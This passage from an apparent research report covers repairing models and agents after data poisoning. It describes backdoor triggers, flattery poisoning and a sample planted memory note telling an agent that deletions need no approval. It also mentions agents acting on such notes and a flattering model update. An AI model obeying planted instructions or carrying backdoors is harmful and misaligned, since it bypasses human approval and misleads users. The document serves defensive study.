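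In one test, the poisoned model gave the attacker's chosen label a probability of roughly 91%. Forgetting a clean group of training data raised this to about 98%, because the poison then made up a larger share of the remaining data. Forgetting a poisoned group lowered it to about 0.1%. This gap is wide enough that the forgetting doesn't have to be very precise.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the software found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Both rates were slightly higher in the test above, which had 50,000 training images and 5,000 poisoned ones. In that test, the software would have missed about 55 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones. Most of the examples it missed had contributed little to the attack. Shan and colleagues also tried to hide the poison by making it resemble ordinary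 data, but this weakened the attack much more than it weakened the tracing. In one face-recognition test, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28%, while 96% of the flagged examples were still poisoned.

These results are impressive, but they all come from image and malware classifiers. The method needs the full training set and an example of the attack succeeding, so it can't help with a backdoor that nobody has seen in use. It is also unclear how well the method would work for flattery. An operator could replace the single wrong answer with a few hundred overly flattering answers, but the method would also flag honest users who like flattery.

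For a chatbot, it would often be more useful to identify accounts than individual ratings. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach for models trained jointly on many users' devices, which identifies the malicious devices after someone has noticed a misclassification.

### Trying to remove the effect without retraining

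Corrective unlearning means adjusting a trained model to remove the effect of bad data, without retraining it from scratch. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods under generous conditions. They supplied each method with the exact set of poisoned examples and allowed it up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. They ran the tests on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small early language model they had trained to judge film reviews.

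No method worked against every attack. In one test, poisoning lowered the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, and further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from full retraining. But further training usually failed against attacks on particular targets, even when the model's general accuracy stayed good. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its error on the poisoned examples, left the classifier no better than guessing in the accuracy test, although it helped against targeted attacks on the same type of classifier.

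Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, so undoing them takes more training. They may also move it in a direction that clean data doesn't affect. For example, if poison changed only the first of a model's two weights and clean data changed only the second, no amount of clean data would bring the first weight back. Experiments with simpler models supported both explanations. The second would also help explain why large amounts of honest feedback do little to dilute some attacks.

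Real operators have less information than these methods received. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods quickly get worse when the operator has identified less than 80% of the bad data.

### Newer methods, and how much they recover

Stored checkpoints can help with repair even when the operator doesn't want to go back to them. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, take a checkpoint from before the bad data, train a copy of it on that data alone, and record how its weights change. They then subtract this change from the current model:

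$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{current}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{old + bad data}} - \theta_{\text{old}})$$

Each $\theta$ is a full set of weights, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the change to subtract. Suppose a checkpoint with two weights is at (1, 1) and training on the bad data moves it to (1.5, 0.8), a change of (0.5, −0.2). If the current model is at (4, 3) and $\alpha$ is 1, the repaired model is at (3.5, 3.2), which keeps most of what the current model has learned since the checkpoint.

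The repair was tested on language models that had learned false information about well-known people and things. The falsehoods lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on questions about these subjects from 64.8% to 44.3%, and the repair raised it to 64.0%. The best of the other methods tested reached 49.2%.

A checkpoint from well before the attack can also work, which helps when slow drift makes the starting point uncertain. With another model, OLMo 2 7B, a checkpoint from immediately before the false data recovered 84% of the loss, and one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier recovered 66%.

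Making a model forget bad data is easier than restoring the behaviour it would have had without that data. When Rezaei and colleagues tested repair using facts about invented authors, the repaired OLMo model stopped giving the answer it had learned on 84% of questions. But its answer most resembled that of a model that had never seen the facts in only 42% of cases. The study tested facts and books, not dispositions, but its results could mean that a model repaired to remove flattery would stop flattering people without returning to its earlier manner.

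Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, study something closer to a change in dispositions. They poisoned summarisation models so that the summaries became toxic, biased, inaccurate or wrong in tone. They then checked the most influential training examples for suspicious content and used gradient ascent to make the models unlearn the suspicious ones. This restored 85% of the original behaviour on average, and 78–82% when the attacker had adapted to the defence. It took between a sixth and a quarter of the computation needed for full retraining.

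That is much better than the earlier results, but a model that keeps learning would start its next update with the remaining 15%, which an attacker could build on. If CodeBot's rate of writing exploits had risen from 2% to 12%, undoing 85% of the rise would leave it at 3.5%.

Other methods need less information about the attack. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to repair a model without its original training data, using a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption. The paper reports that this nearly eliminates backdoors with little damage to the model. The operator still has to guess the kind of corruption correctly.

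It may be possible to remove backdoors that nobody has found. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put up to eight backdoors into each of six language models and then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the trigger that made the model switch to German also disabled the one for French. Training on clean text alone disabled neither. The researchers suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. However, two backdoors that made the model output a fixed sentence still worked almost every time after the other types had been removed.

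Repairs can also damage the model's other abilities. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) reports that one existing repair method lowered a model's score on a broad knowledge test from 39.7% to 11.9%. When the researchers first got the model to output its trigger and then used the trigger in the repair, the score fell by only 0.3 points.

An operator who catches an attack early may not need any of these methods. With a clean checkpoint from ten days ago, the operator has to repeat only ten days of updates, whereas most research on unlearning assumes the alternative is to repeat all of the training. Unlearning is more useful when the attack began long ago, or as a temporary measure during retraining.

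### Deleting a note from an agent's memory

An operator can delete a false note from an agent's memory, but the agent may have already used it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that deleting only the visible entry can leave traces that the agent can still retrieve. For example, the agent may have repeated a false note about skipping approvals in a weekly summary. To find these copies, the operator needs a record of which notes contributed to which summaries and actions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends such records because they let an operator quarantine everything derived from a bad source and rerun the work from a safe point.

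*memorywire* (2026) includes a direct test of recovery. The researchers added 30 harmful entries of five types to an agent's memory and compared seven ways to clean it up. They scored each by

$$\text{score} = \frac{2\,E\,U}{E + U} \times R$$

where $E$ is how much of the poison the method removed, $U$ is how much useful memory it kept, and $R$ is how well it prevented the poison from coming back. Doing nothing scores zero because $E$ is zero, and wiping the memory scores zero because $U$ is zero.

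The best method, which deleted every entry from an untrusted source, scored 0.64 and removed four of the five types of poison. The fifth type was a harmful instruction inside an otherwise legitimate entry from a trusted source, such as "The payment server moved in May, and deletions on it no longer need approval." No automatic method could remove the instruction without also losing the fact, so *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) faces the same problem. It gradually weakens suspicious memories instead of deleting them at once, and reinforces the harmless ones.

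An agent's memory is easier to repair than its model's weights, because a person can rewrite the note about the payment server in a minute and nobody can edit weights that precisely. But this advantage disappears if the operator has also trained the model on conversations in which the agent followed the note, since deleting the note then leaves its effect in the weights. Deleting the note also doesn't restore any files the agent has deleted.

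Restoring an agent's whole memory from a backup is quicker but can bring back old permissions. If a company withdrew the agent's access to customer records last week, a backup from ten days ago may contain a note that the access is allowed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, concludes that a rollback must never give an agent more authority than it has now.

### Few public accounts of recovery

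Companies rarely publish the details of a rollback, although OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update and Cloudflare's account of its outage are detailed. Microsoft's mail service has had several relevant failures, but little public information about them is available. On April 25, 2025, users noticed that the service was treating messages from Gmail accounts as spam. According to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025), Microsoft blamed a machine-learning model and reported on May 2 that it had fixed the problem. BleepingComputer's *Microsoft disables bad spam rule flagging all sent emails as junk* reports another case, in which Microsoft disabled a faulty rule that had marked outgoing mail as junk.

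When Exchange Online later raised false phishing alerts, engineers reviewed the quarantined messages and released the legitimate ones. Microsoft did not disclose how many customers were affected, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Investigates Exchange Online Issue Causing False Phishing Alerts*. Restoring an old model would not have delivered the quarantined messages, so an operator may have to correct a model's past decisions as well as the model itself.

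No attacker is known to have caused any of these failures, and there seems to be no public post-mortem of a company recovering a deployed language model from deliberate poisoning. Companies have some reason not to publish one, since attackers could learn from the details what had worked. Research on agents does little to fill this gap. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's memory, and that none reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost.
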